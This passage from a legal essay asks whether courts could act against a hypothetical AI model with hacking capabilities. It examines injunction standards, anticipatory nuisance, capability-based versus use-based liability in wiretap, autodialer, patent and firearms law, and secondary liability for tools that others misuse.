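The hospital might instead ask a federal agency to act against Model M, and sue the agency if it refuses. The Supreme Court made such suits difficult in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and the agency declined. The Court held that judges should presume they have no power to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, because the agency has to decide where to spend its staff and money and judge which cases it is likely to win. Congress can overcome that presumption by writing guidelines for when the agency must enforce the law.

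In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles ruin lands in Utah that federal law required it to keep fit to become protected wilderness. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a judge can compel an agency to act only if it has failed to take a *discrete* action that the law *requires*. The general duty to preserve the land was too broad for a judge to enforce in this way. The justices feared that judges would otherwise end up supervising the agency's daily work.

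A refusal to write new rules gets slightly more scrutiny. The Court reviewed such a refusal in *Massachusetts v. EPA* but described this kind of review as extremely limited. It told EPA to give reasons based on the statute and did not order the agency to adopt any rule.

The wording of a statute therefore matters a great deal for AI. If Congress told an agency to test every model above a certain size within 90 days, a court could order the agency to do an overdue test. If Congress told it only to protect the public from dangerous AI, the hospital probably could not get a court to order a test of Model M, however alarming the evidence.

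### "Likely" irreparable harm

Suppose the hospital gets past standing and ripeness in its suit against the developer. It would want a *preliminary injunction*, an order that applies until the court reaches a final decision. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court listed four things a plaintiff must establish to get one:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
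- the balance of hardships favours it;
- the order is in the public interest.

Harm is irreparable if a later payment of money cannot put it right, as with a patient's death.

In *Winter*, environmental groups claimed that sonar the Navy used in training off southern California injured whales and other marine mammals. The Navy replied that it had trained in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury. The lower courts had restricted the exercises, holding that a *possibility* of irreparable harm was enough because the groups had a strong case. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too lenient and required that irreparable harm be *likely*. It then lifted the restrictions the Navy had contested, reasoning that the need for trained crews outweighed even a proven injury to the whales.

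Justice Ginsburg dissented. The Navy's own assessment had predicted hundreds of physical injuries to marine mammals, which she thought was likely harm by any standard. She also pointed out that courts had long used a sliding scale, sometimes accepting a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win. She did not read the majority opinion as abolishing that approach.

Such scales may not help someone who fears an unlikely disaster. The Eighth Circuit, whose territory includes Minnesota, adopted a flexible test in 1981. According to a case summary by Hall Approved, the test lets a plaintiff get an injunction with less than an even chance of winning if the other factors are strong enough, but the plaintiff must always show a threat of irreparable harm.

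Timing is also a problem for the hospital, because a preliminary injunction guards against harm that would occur before the final decision. If the hospital faces a 2% chance each year of an attack with Model M, the chance is about 4% over a two-year lawsuit and about 18% over ten years, but the court can deal with the later years after a trial. A judge would not ordinarily call either figure likely.

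### Orders granted because the plaintiff fears

Courts issued orders against future harm long before *Winter*. English judges call such an order a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". It developed in equity, the body of law in which judges could order people to act or stop acting when money would be an inadequate remedy.

In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker on the River Irwell who needed very pure water sought an injunction against an alkali company that was piling up waste beside the river about a mile and a half upstream. In a few years the heap would begin to leak a poisonous liquid. The judge required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage, and refused the injunction. He reasoned that the company might keep the liquid out of the river with care, and that someone might find a way to make it harmless before the leak started. The paper maker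 could sue again if the danger came closer. An AI developer could make much the same argument about safeguards it has not yet built.

Later English judges have been less strict about how likely the harm must be. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1975), a man had cut into a slope below a farmhouse, creating a risk that the ground would eventually slip and damage the house. The Court of Appeal said that a plaintiff need not prove any fixed degree of probability, and that the aim was justice between the parties in the circumstances.

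The American counterpart is *anticipatory nuisance*, under which a court can sometimes stop a nuisance before it begins. A private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of land, and a public nuisance is one that affects rights shared by the whole community, such as health and safety. People who want to halt AI development have begun to bring nuisance claims, so the requirements for winning one are relevant here.

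### The landfill at Wilsonville

SCA Services ran a landfill for hazardous chemicals on 130 acres in and beside the village of Wilsonville, Illinois. It buried cyanide, arsenic, mercury, pesticides and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs, toxic compounds once common in electrical equipment) in seven trenches, mostly in steel drums. An abandoned coal mine lay about 312 feet below. The state's environmental agency had approved the site and issued 185 permits for individual deliveries.

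The village sued in April 1977, soon after the site opened, and the county, the local farm bureau and the state attorney general also brought claims. The trial took 104 days and produced a record of more than 13,000 pages. The judge ordered SCA to close the landfill, dig up the waste and restore the land. An appeals court called the questions "very difficult" but upheld the order, and the Illinois Supreme Court also upheld it in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981).

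The plaintiffs' experts described several ways in which the chemicals could escape:

- **Sinking ground.** A mining engineer, Nolan Augenbaugh, had found cracks in a wheat field about half a mile away, where the ground above the mine was sinking. He dug a trench there and poured green dye into a crack ten feet from it. The dye reached the trench within 25 minutes. He expected similar cracks at the landfill, through which chemicals could reach the groundwater.
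- **Leaky soil.** State officials had suggested that water should pass through the soil at such a site no faster than 1 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres per second. One of SCA's own experts measured rates 10 to 700 times as high.
- **Overflow.** Water could enter the trenches through the cracks, fill them like a bathtub and carry chemicals to the surface.
- **Explosion or fire.** A biochemist, Arthur Zahalsky, believed that air would reach the drums and that chemicals from different drums would react. SCA challenged him to write out the exact reaction and he could not, but he gave examples of materials in the same trench that might set one another alight.

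SCA's experts answered that any sinking would be shallow and repairable, and that the chemicals would not react as Zahalsky feared. SCA also argued that a court should act only on a "dangerous probability" of harm. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that standard and adopted a similar one from a leading textbook, under which a judge may forbid an activity that will "highly probably" lead to a nuisance but may leave the plaintiff to sue afterwards if the danger is merely uncertain. The court found that the danger met this test and said it did not have to wait for the chemicals to escape.

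Zahalsky and a colleague had testified only that an explosion was "entirely possible". The finding of high probability makes more sense when all the routes are considered together, since any one of them would have been enough for an escape. Four independent routes, each with a 40% chance of an escape, would give a chance of at least one escape of 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Each additional route therefore strengthened the plaintiffs' case, unlike the additional steps in *Clapper*, which made the plaintiffs' case there weaker.

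The permits did not protect SCA because state officials had relied on the company's data, which the trial had shown to be wrong. A developer whose model has passed a regulator's review could face the same problem if the review relied on the developer's own tests.

*Wilsonville* is still a weaker precedent for unused capabilities than it first appears. Trucks had already spilled chemicals in the main street, and residents complained of dust and smells that burned their eyes. The Illinois Supreme Court therefore described the nuisance as already present, with only the greater damage still to come. The waste was also in the ground beneath the people it threatened, and it could harm them without a criminal deciding to release it.

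### Probability times loss

Justice Ryan agreed with the result in *Wilsonville* but thought "highly probable" was too rigid a test. He believed the required probability should fall as the severity of the possible harm rises. Otherwise, he warned, an extremely dangerous activity could continue until an entire community was on the brink of disaster.

Ryan did not write a formula, but his idea is close to comparing an expected loss with the cost of preventing it. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the cost of the injunction to everyone it affects. If the order would remove the danger completely, it is worth making when:

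p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

Suppose closing a plant would cost $50 million. If an accident would do $100 million of damage, the judge should close the plant only if an accident is more likely than not. If an accident would do $5 billion of damage, a probability above 1% is enough. It is sensible to require a lower probability when the potential damage is greater, and a fixed threshold cannot do this.

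The formula becomes less useful when the loss is enormous and the probability tiny. If keeping Model M off the market would cost its users and developer $1 billion, and a plaintiff fears a catastrophe with a loss of $1,000 trillion, the formula would justify an injunction at any probability above one in a million. At one in a billion, the expected loss would be only $1 million, a thousandth of the cost. No expert can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so the result would depend on a number that nobody knows. A plaintiff could also overcome any doubt about the probability by imagining a larger loss. The developer could do the same by claiming a one-in-a-million chance that Model M will help prevent an equally terrible pandemic.

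An injunction also rarely removes a danger completely. What matters is how far it lowers the probability, from p₀ without the order to p₁ with it:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

If criminals can get an equally capable model from another developer, p₁ is almost as high as p₀ and a ban on Model M achieves little. The order may also create new dangers. At Wilsonville, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that digging up the drums could cause leaks, fires and explosions. Similarly, a ban on Model M would stop hospitals from using it to find flaws in their own networks.

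Ryan's approach can still work where judges have evidence for estimating the risk. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping mine waste into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos had turned up in the drinking water of nearby towns. The Eighth Circuit could not say that the fibres would more likely than not make anyone ill. It still held that the dumping had to stop, because the federal and state governments had sued under a pollution statute that covered discharges "endangering" health, and doctors had reasonable grounds for concern. But since the danger was uncertain, the court gave the company time to find another way to dispose of the waste instead of shutting the plant at once.

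A narrower order costs less, so a smaller risk can justify it. If a cyberattack using Model M would do $5 billion of damage, a ban costing $1 billion makes sense only if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than 20 percentage points. An order to keep the model's existing safeguards on might cost $5 million, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance by more than 0.1 percentage points.

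## Tests that turn on capability and tests that turn on actual use

The rules on standing, ripeness and injunctions all require a judge to estimate how likely a future harm is, but some other legal rules do not. A *capability test* applies because of what a device or system can do. An *actual-use test* applies only once someone has used it in a particular way. American law has both, often on the same subject. Under federal law, a gun that can fire several shots with one pull of the trigger is a machine gun even if its owner has never loaded it. Using a gun in a robbery is a separate crime, and a person does not commit it just by having a gun that could be used in one.

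A capability test would help the hospital that fears Model M, because the hospital would not have to predict what any criminal will do. The most useful recent examples come from eavesdropping suits in California, where federal judges have disagreed about whether a software company is liable for what it *could* do with other people's conversations.

### The tape recorder and the friend on the line

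The California Invasion of Privacy Act dates from 1967. The Northern District of California's *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2023) sets out four ways to violate its main wiretapping section:

1. tapping a telephone line;
2. reading a message in transit, or trying to learn what it means, without the consent of everyone involved;
3. using information obtained in either of those ways;
4. helping someone else do any of these things.

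A victim can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any financial loss.

People cannot eavesdrop on their own conversations, so the second item covers only outsiders. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man secretly recorded his own phone call and played the tape to someone else, and a California appeals court held that he had not broken the law. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen on an extension while she spoke to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that the friend had eavesdropped.

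Many websites now use another company's software to record what visitors type and click. Judges have had to decide whether that company is more like a tape recorder the website uses or a friend the website lets listen in.

In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the weight-loss company Noom used recording software from a vendor, FullStory. Judge Laurel Beeler compared the software to a tape recorder because it let Noom analyse its own data and the plaintiff had not alleged that FullStory used the data for itself. Lawyers call this actual-use test the *extension test* because the vendor counts as an extension of its client.

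Florentino Javier entered health details on Assurance's website to get a life insurance quote, while software from a vendor, ActiveProspect, recorded his keystrokes. Judge Charles Breyer held that ActiveProspect could be an outsider if it had the capability to use the recordings for its own purposes, whether or not it ever did. He dismissed the claim anyway because Javier had sued too late.

*Ribas* supports the capability test because the friend was an eavesdropper as soon as she listened, whatever she did with the information later. But almost any company that stores a client's data on its own servers could look at it, so under this test very few modern vendors would count as tape recorders.

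### Google's call-centre AI

Misael Ambriz called Verizon's customer service line, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. A virtual agent spoke to him first. When a human took over, the software transcribed the conversation and suggested replies. Ambriz sued Google for listening to the call without his consent.

In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California dismissed the plaintiff's first complaint because the wiretapping section exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Google had been acting as Verizon's agent. She doubted that he could fix the problem but let him try. His amended complaint also covered calls to other kinds of business, including a large home improvement chain.

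Lin allowed this version to proceed in February 2025. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes four defences that she rejected. Google argued that the software had done the listening and was not a "person", but Lin held that Google was a legal person and had acted through its technology. Google also denied reading anything in transit, but the complaint described software that transcribed calls and identified what callers wanted as they spoke. Lin also rejected the argument that the law did not clearly cover mobile phones, because a smartphone is still a telephone instrument.

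Google's remaining defence was that it had merely supplied a tool. Lin adopted the capability test, reasoning that the statute already had a separate clause about using intercepted information and that she should not read a use requirement into the other clauses. She found evidence of capability in Google's terms, which allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business customer agreed.

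According to the law firm Goodwin, Google replied that it had not trained its models on the calls and could do so only with its customers' permission. *Extension Vs. Capability* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that Lin held that these contractual limits did not change what Google was able to do. A court could reach a similar conclusion about an AI developer that relies on its own usage policy, since a company can rewrite its policy without changing the model.

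*Ambriz* has two important limits. Lin was deciding a motion to dismiss, so Google could still contest the facts later. Capability also settled only whether Google counted as an outsider, and the plaintiffs still had to allege that Google had transcribed and analysed their calls. Lin did not hold that a company breaks the law merely by owning software that could listen to people. Such a holding would be the closer parallel to Model M.

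Another judge of the same court adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* in August 2025, citing a growing number of rulings in its favour (National Law Review, *Extra Large PII-zza*, 2025). Eliza Taylor had phoned Domino's to order a delivery and given her address and payment details to ConverseNow's AI assistant. But she also alleged that ConverseNow actually used callers' data to improve its product, so she might have passed the extension test too. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, decided in November 2025, the judge likewise accepted that "mere capability" was enough, but the complaint also alleged actual use (Farley and Saladrigas, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, 2026). *Ambriz* is therefore the best evidence that the capability test can change a result.

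### A vendor that could read the messages

A plaintiff can satisfy the capability test and still lose. In *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.*, a second case about ActiveProspect, the company argued that it had no practical way to exploit its recordings because it kept no index connecting them to particular people or websites and could not retrieve large numbers of them at once. Breyer (2025) was not persuaded, because a few employees with "superuser" access could open clients' accounts and watch the recordings, although the evidence showed them doing so only to fix problems.

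The judge nevertheless ruled for the defendants without a trial. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that violating the statute requires gaining access to communications while they are in transit, which ActiveProspect had not done.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court reached a similar result three months later in *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025). A customer complained that Salesforce, which helped run Converse's website chat, had intercepted her messages. Her evidence was that Salesforce encrypted every message and that various Salesforce accounts had logged in. The judges held that, at best, this showed Salesforce *could* read messages. The clause she relied on applied only if Salesforce had read hers or tried to.

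The decision is not binding precedent, but the law firm Fisher Phillips expects companies to cite it in suits over AI call tools. It may help them less than they hope, because *Gutierrez* protects a vendor that carries or stores messages without examining them, while a product like Google's has to process a caller's words during the call to suggest a reply.

### Whether a federal court may hear the claim

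A statute can cover the defendant's conduct even when the plaintiff has no injury that a federal court can consider. Under *TransUnion*, a legislature cannot turn a harmless event into a concrete injury by creating a right to sue over it.

When Ashley Popa browsed a pet-supply website, Microsoft software called Clarity recorded her clicks and mouse movements so that the retailer could replay her visit. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law and argued that any violation of a privacy statute was a sufficient injury. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, Rakoff (2025), writing as a visiting judge, compared her complaint with privacy claims that courts have traditionally recognised, such as one against a man who spends two weeks photographing a neighbour's bedroom through a telescope. Clarity had gathered, at most, Popa's pet-store preferences and the name of her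 street. Rakoff thought this was more like a shop assistant watching which aisles attract customers. He left open whether similar software could cause an injury if it captured medical or financial details.

The conflict between *Ambriz* and *Popa* seems narrower than Aiello suggests in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, which argues that the two cases set incompatible standards and that the capability test may become unenforceable in federal court. Nobody disputed that Microsoft had collected Popa's information, and she lost because it was so ordinary. Secretly listening to a phone call is much closer to a traditional invasion of privacy. An Illinois federal judge found standing for that reason in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* in January 2026, where a patient complained that an AI service had transcribed calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas explain that the judge then dismissed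 her claim because the federal Wiretap Act exempts interceptions that are part of a communications provider's ordinary business.

A plaintiff has a much harder time when the only injury alleged is the capability itself. In *Thele v. Google*, two users objected that Google had switched on its Gemini AI features by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. They alleged that Gemini "could have" picked up financial, medical or employment information. In July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case because, as the litigator Vivian Wen recounts, the users had not identified any personal data that Gemini had actually accessed or used. The allegation that Gemini "could be used to track their data" did not amount to an injury in fact. They also could not seek an injunction, because they could remove any future risk by turning the features off.

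Wise allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026), so evidence about their own messages might have saved the case. The hospital has a stronger argument for an injunction than the Gmail users did, because it has no setting that would disable other people's copies of Model M. But it has the same basic problem as they did, because it can describe only what the technology might do to it.

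*Popa* has also made it harder to bring these claims as class actions. Later in July, a judge in *Lewis v. Magnite* refused to let people tracked by an advertising company sue as a group. Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026) explains that the judge would have had to examine what the company collected about each person to know who had an injury. The Ninth Circuit could clarify the law in *Drummer v. CoStar Group*. In June 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Drummer v. CoStar Group, Inc* (2026) filing urged the court to hold that collecting internet addresses injures nobody and that the California act covers only telephone communications.

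A dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether the company broke the law. California state courts can hear claims under the act without applying Article III, and patients have already sued there over AI tools that record medical appointments. If a company moves such a case to federal court and the plaintiff lacks standing, the federal judge generally has to send it back to state court. A state judge could therefore decide how far the capability test goes.

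### Phones, beepers and locked software

Older telephone disputes show how easily a capability test can become too broad. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", which it defines as equipment with the *capacity* to store or produce numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. Someone who receives an illegal call can claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that "capacity" included what equipment could do after being modified, for example with new software.

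The D.C. Circuit rejected that reading in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018). The FCC's definition seemed to cover every smartphone in the country, because anyone can turn one into an autodialer by downloading an app. In the judges' hypothetical, a woman who texts a party invitation to ten people without their prior consent would owe at least $5,000.

The FCC's opponents wanted to count only a device's present abilities, but the D.C. Circuit doubted that this limit resolved much. Even a finished autodialer must be turned on, so any idea of capacity involves some further act. The judges thought it more useful to consider how much someone would have to do to make the device work as an autodialer, which could range from flipping a switch to completely rebuilding the equipment.

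They also discussed a dissenting FCC commissioner's suggestion to apply the law only to callers who used the autodialing function to make the call. Capability would still define the equipment, but liability would depend on how the call was made. That would protect the woman with the party invitations from liability, however broadly the FCC defined capacity.

In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law in another way, holding that equipment counts as an autodialer only if it can use a random or sequential number generator. Facebook had sent Noah Duguid security alerts about an account he said he had never opened. He argued that equipment without such a generator still counted if it could store numbers and dial them automatically. The Court rejected this, partly because almost every modern mobile phone can do those things.

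The issue in *ACA International* was how much work it would take to make a device perform a forbidden function, and in *Duguid* it was how to describe the function. Both questions matter for AI. A rule covering any model "able to help with hacking" would include almost every model that can write code, while a rule limited to models that can carry out a 32-step attack on a company network without human help would include far fewer.

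The Supreme Court used an actual-use test for police searches in *United States v. Karo* (1984). Federal drug agents had hidden a radio beeper in a can of ether that James Karo and his associates wanted to use to extract cocaine from clothing. The Court held that giving them the can was not a search, because it created only a potential invasion of privacy. Monitoring the beeper while it was in a private house was a search, which required a warrant. Justice Stevens disagreed about the can because he thought the agents had interfered with the owner's property as soon as they hid the beeper in it.

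*Karo* makes sense if the harm lies in what the agents learn, because they learn nothing from a beeper they don't monitor. It fits less well with a danger that may be impossible to undo. Courts can exclude evidence after an illegal search, but they have no way to reverse an attack that has closed a hospital.

Patent law contains both kinds of test, sometimes in the same case. In *Finjan v. Secure Computing* (2010), Finjan owned patents on scanning downloads for malicious code. Its competitors sold security products containing a similar scanner, which was locked until the customer bought a key. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that the locked products infringed the patent claims that covered a *system*, because the code was already there, just as a parked car contains an engine. For the claims that covered a *method*, Finjan had to show that someone had carried out the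 steps in the United States. It lost on those claims because its evidence showed only that the competitors had run the scanner in tests in Germany.

The Federal Circuit set a limit on *Finjan* four years later in *Nazomi v. Nokia* (2014). Nazomi's patents covered a way of using hardware to run Java programs faster. Western Digital and Sling Media sold devices whose processors contained suitable hardware, but the devices lacked the software needed to use it. Nazomi argued that installing the software would be like unlocking the scanner in *Finjan*. The court instead treated the installation as a modification, so the devices did not infringe as sold, even though a customer might have made them infringe by installing the software.

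### Applying the tests to latent capabilities

A capability that is known but has never been used is the simplest to classify. Model M's hacking skill would satisfy a capability test because of its simulated break-ins, but it would fail an actual-use test such as the one in *Karo*.

A capability that testers have missed could also satisfy a capability test, because it exists whether or not anybody has found it. Patent law is partly similar, since a seller can infringe a patent without knowing about it. But a rule that punished developers only for capabilities that were discovered could discourage them from looking, so a legislature that adopts a capability test may also need to require developers to test their systems.

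*Finjan* and *Ambriz* suggest that a capability blocked by safeguards can still count, but the comparison with *Finjan* is imperfect because the companies in that case wanted customers to buy the keys they sold, while an AI developer wants its safeguards to hold. A safeguard may also stop some people but not others. If Model M refuses nearly every harmful request, a casual user may be unable to use its hacking skill, but the developer's own engineers or a thief with a copy of the model still could. A rule about what a model "can do" should therefore specify who is using the model.

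The reasoning in *Nazomi* suggests that a capability should not count if it is reachable only after further training or added tools. But a safety law that followed *Nazomi* closely would oddly exempt a model published without the scaffolding that makes it dangerous, even if anyone could add that scaffolding in an afternoon. The rule is easier to defend in patent law, where the patent owner can usually sue whoever adds the missing piece, than in AI safety, where that person may be an anonymous criminal and a later lawsuit would give little protection.

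### How much modification counts

A capability test that ignores modifications is easy to evade, but one that counts every possible modification covers almost everything. Firearms law addresses this by including in its definition of a machine gun any weapon that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the Eighth Circuit held that a disabled gun qualified even though restoring it would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop.

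The Supreme Court considered a similar phrase in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a challenge to a federal rule on kits for making guns at home. The statute covers weapons that a person may "readily" convert to fire a projectile. Someone who had never seen such a kit built a working pistol from one in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The Court upheld the rule 7–2 but accepted that a less complete kit might fall outside the statute.

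These cases suggest that lawmakers do not need an exact limit. Judges can weigh time, skill, equipment and expense, and evaluators could measure the same things for an AI model. A law might cover Model M if a skilled programmer could restore its hacking ability within a week for less than $10,000. Evaluators could then test whether the law applies by trying to restore that ability within those limits.

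A fixed budget becomes less suitable as technology gets cheaper. Suppose the developer removes Model M's hacking ability before publishing its weights, and restoring the ability would cost $40,000, which is over the budget. The law would not cover the model. If the cost halves every year, it will be $5,000 after three years, and the law will cover the same model even though the developer can no longer recall the copies. Lawmakers could assess each model only on its release date, which gives developers certainty but ignores dangerous abilities that later become cheap to restore. Or they could keep reassessing it, which would hold developers responsible for advances they did not make. A compromise would be to assess the model at release but allow for the tools and prices that experts expect over the next few years.

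The cost of modification also means little unless it is compared with the cost of giving an ordinary model the same ability. If restoring Model M's ability costs $5,000 and modifying the ordinary model costs $2 million, Model M supplies most of what a criminal needs. If modifying the ordinary model costs $6,000, restricting Model M would achieve very little. A limit based on this difference would target the models that add significantly to the danger, but evaluators would have to test the alternatives too. Some AI laws avoid part of this testing by using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough substitute for ability.

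Lawmakers could instead borrow the dissenting commissioner's idea from the autodialer dispute and define dangerous models broadly, but impose liability only when someone uses the dangerous function. This would spare developers and ordinary users penalties for abilities nobody exploits. But it would leave latent capabilities unregulated until the first attack, so it would suit a rule for compensation better than one for preventing catastrophe.

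## Liability for tools that others might misuse

If a criminal uses Model M to shut down the hospital's emergency department, the hospital can sue the criminal, but it will probably gain little because such people are hard to find and can rarely pay. The hospital would therefore rather sue the developer. Legal responsibility for someone else's wrong is called *secondary liability*, and American judges have worked out its limits in cases about video recorders, file-sharing software, internet connections and guns.

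### Video recorders and file-sharing software

In the 1970s Sony began selling the Betamax, which recorded television programmes at home. Film studios sued, arguing that Sony was responsible for customers who copied the studios' work without permission. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Many owners recorded programmes only to watch them later, which the majority considered lawful. The machine only had to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" for Sony to avoid liability.

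That is a capability test, but unlike the ones in wiretap law, it protects the company. Sony had to show only that the machine could serve a substantial lawful purpose, not that most of its customers obeyed the law.

The defendants in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and argued that its lawful uses protected them from liability. The studios estimated that about 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted works. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a company that sets out to promote infringement can be liable for it, even if its product also has lawful uses. The defendants had tried to attract former users of an earlier infringing service, had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been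 enough by itself to make them liable.

### Knowing about misuse and doing little

Neither case settled whether a company is liable when it knows about misuse but does not encourage it. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent it 163,148 notices that someone had used a particular connection to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

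All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that the service has no substantial lawful use, the test from *Sony*. Showing only that the provider knew about infringement and failed to stop it is not enough.

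Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seems to have rejected a standard that appeals courts had applied for more than 50 years, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it was enough for liability. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result. She objected that an internet provider could now safely serve a customer who says another company cut him off for piracy. She would have let the record companies argue that Cox had aided and abetted its subscribers, but she thought that argument would fail too, because Cox knew which connection had been used to infringe but not who had used it. It could have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

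*Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) criticizes the majority for distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent", but also warns critics against overlooking the larger picture. The ruling interprets the Copyright Act, so it would not decide a suit over a cyberattack, but it suggests that the current justices are reluctant to hold companies liable for what their customers do.

### Guns and morphine

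The U.S. Supreme Court had shown the same reluctance a year earlier in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico has one gun shop, yet its government says that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at crime scenes there come from the United States. It sued seven American manufacturers, mainly for negligence. A 2005 federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over crimes others commit with their products, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had knowingly broken a gun law themselves. It argued that they had done so by aiding and abetting dealers who sold illegally to traffickers.

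Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that aiders and abettors must take part in a crime "as in something that [they] wish to bring about". They must usually help with a specific crime and do more than fail to prevent it. A merchant who sells to everyone on the same terms does not become an accomplice by knowing that some buyers will break the law.

Kagan contrasted two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times the most an ordinary doctor would need. The pharmacy gave him discounts and pressed him to buy after federal officials had warned it that it was supplying lawbreaking doctors. The Court upheld its conviction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), social media companies knew that supporters of the terrorist group ISIS were using their platforms to recruit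 and raise money. The Court held that treating these supporters like other users did not make the companies accomplices to an ISIS attack.

Mexico's case looked more like *Twitter*. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the dealers who were breaking the law. The Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew such dealers existed and could have done more to find them, but it called this indifference rather than assistance. The cartels liked certain products, such as a pistol bearing a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, but this did not help Mexico's case because law-abiding customers might like them too.

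### Reviews of a dog shampoo

In all these cases except perhaps *Sony*, everyone agreed that people had misused the product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, brought an AI case without identifying any actual misuse. It could do this because the FTC Act prohibits practices that are *likely* to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. As a public enforcer, the FTC also did not have to show that it had been injured itself.

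Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing service with 43 functions, including writing emails, blog posts and, from April 2021, customer reviews. Users chose a tone and typed in a few words, according to the FTC's *Complaint* of September 2024. Given only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the service wrote that the reviewer's dog smelled better than ever, shed less and had a shinier coat.

The FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. Rytr settled, and the final order, which was to last 20 years, banned it from offering any service "dedicated to" generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The wording would not have covered a general writing tool that could also produce reviews.

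Two of the five commissioners dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) mainly attacked the "means and instrumentalities" charge. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) mainly attacked the unfairness charge. The majority had concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, and the dissenters disputed every step of the reasoning behind that conclusion.

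The majority first argued that the generated text contained invented details and so would almost certainly be false for whoever posted it. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the case, stressed that users did not have to enter anything about their experience with the product. Holyoak replied that the FTC had not shown any particular draft to be untrue. A draft also does not deceive anyone until someone publishes it.

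The FTC majority assumed that users would publish Rytr's draft reviews unchanged. Holyoak pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted one. She also wondered why Rytr would offer up to three versions of each review to compare if it expected customers to post them blindly. Ferguson thought that if fraud were the only use, the FTC should have been able to find an example.

The majority's best evidence was the volume of reviews. In December 2022, one subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, almost one a minute for the whole month. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of these seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them, but there was no evidence that any had reached a consumer.

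Consumer Reports (2024) argued that Rytr's design made misleading reviews by far the most likely use. Ferguson answered that the tool had "both lawful and unlawful potential uses", because a customer could ask for a first draft and correct it. If lawful uses didn't matter, he wrote, the FTC's theory would also condemn makers of pencils, paper and smartphones. Holyoak suggested that even a wrong draft could be useful. For example, a dog owner who reads in a draft that a shampoo reduces shedding might remember that her own dog has been shedding more, and say so in her review.

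The two sides were partly counting different things. Rytr earned $3.8 million in a year, and its most expensive plan cost $348 a year if paid monthly. If the money came from subscriptions, the company had at least 10,900 paying customers, and the 630 who had generated more than 100 reviews each were at most about 6% of them. But 24 subscribers had generated more than 10,000 reviews each, or over 240,000 in total. Most of the feature's output may have been dishonest even though most of its users were honest, because an honest shopper does not need many reviews.

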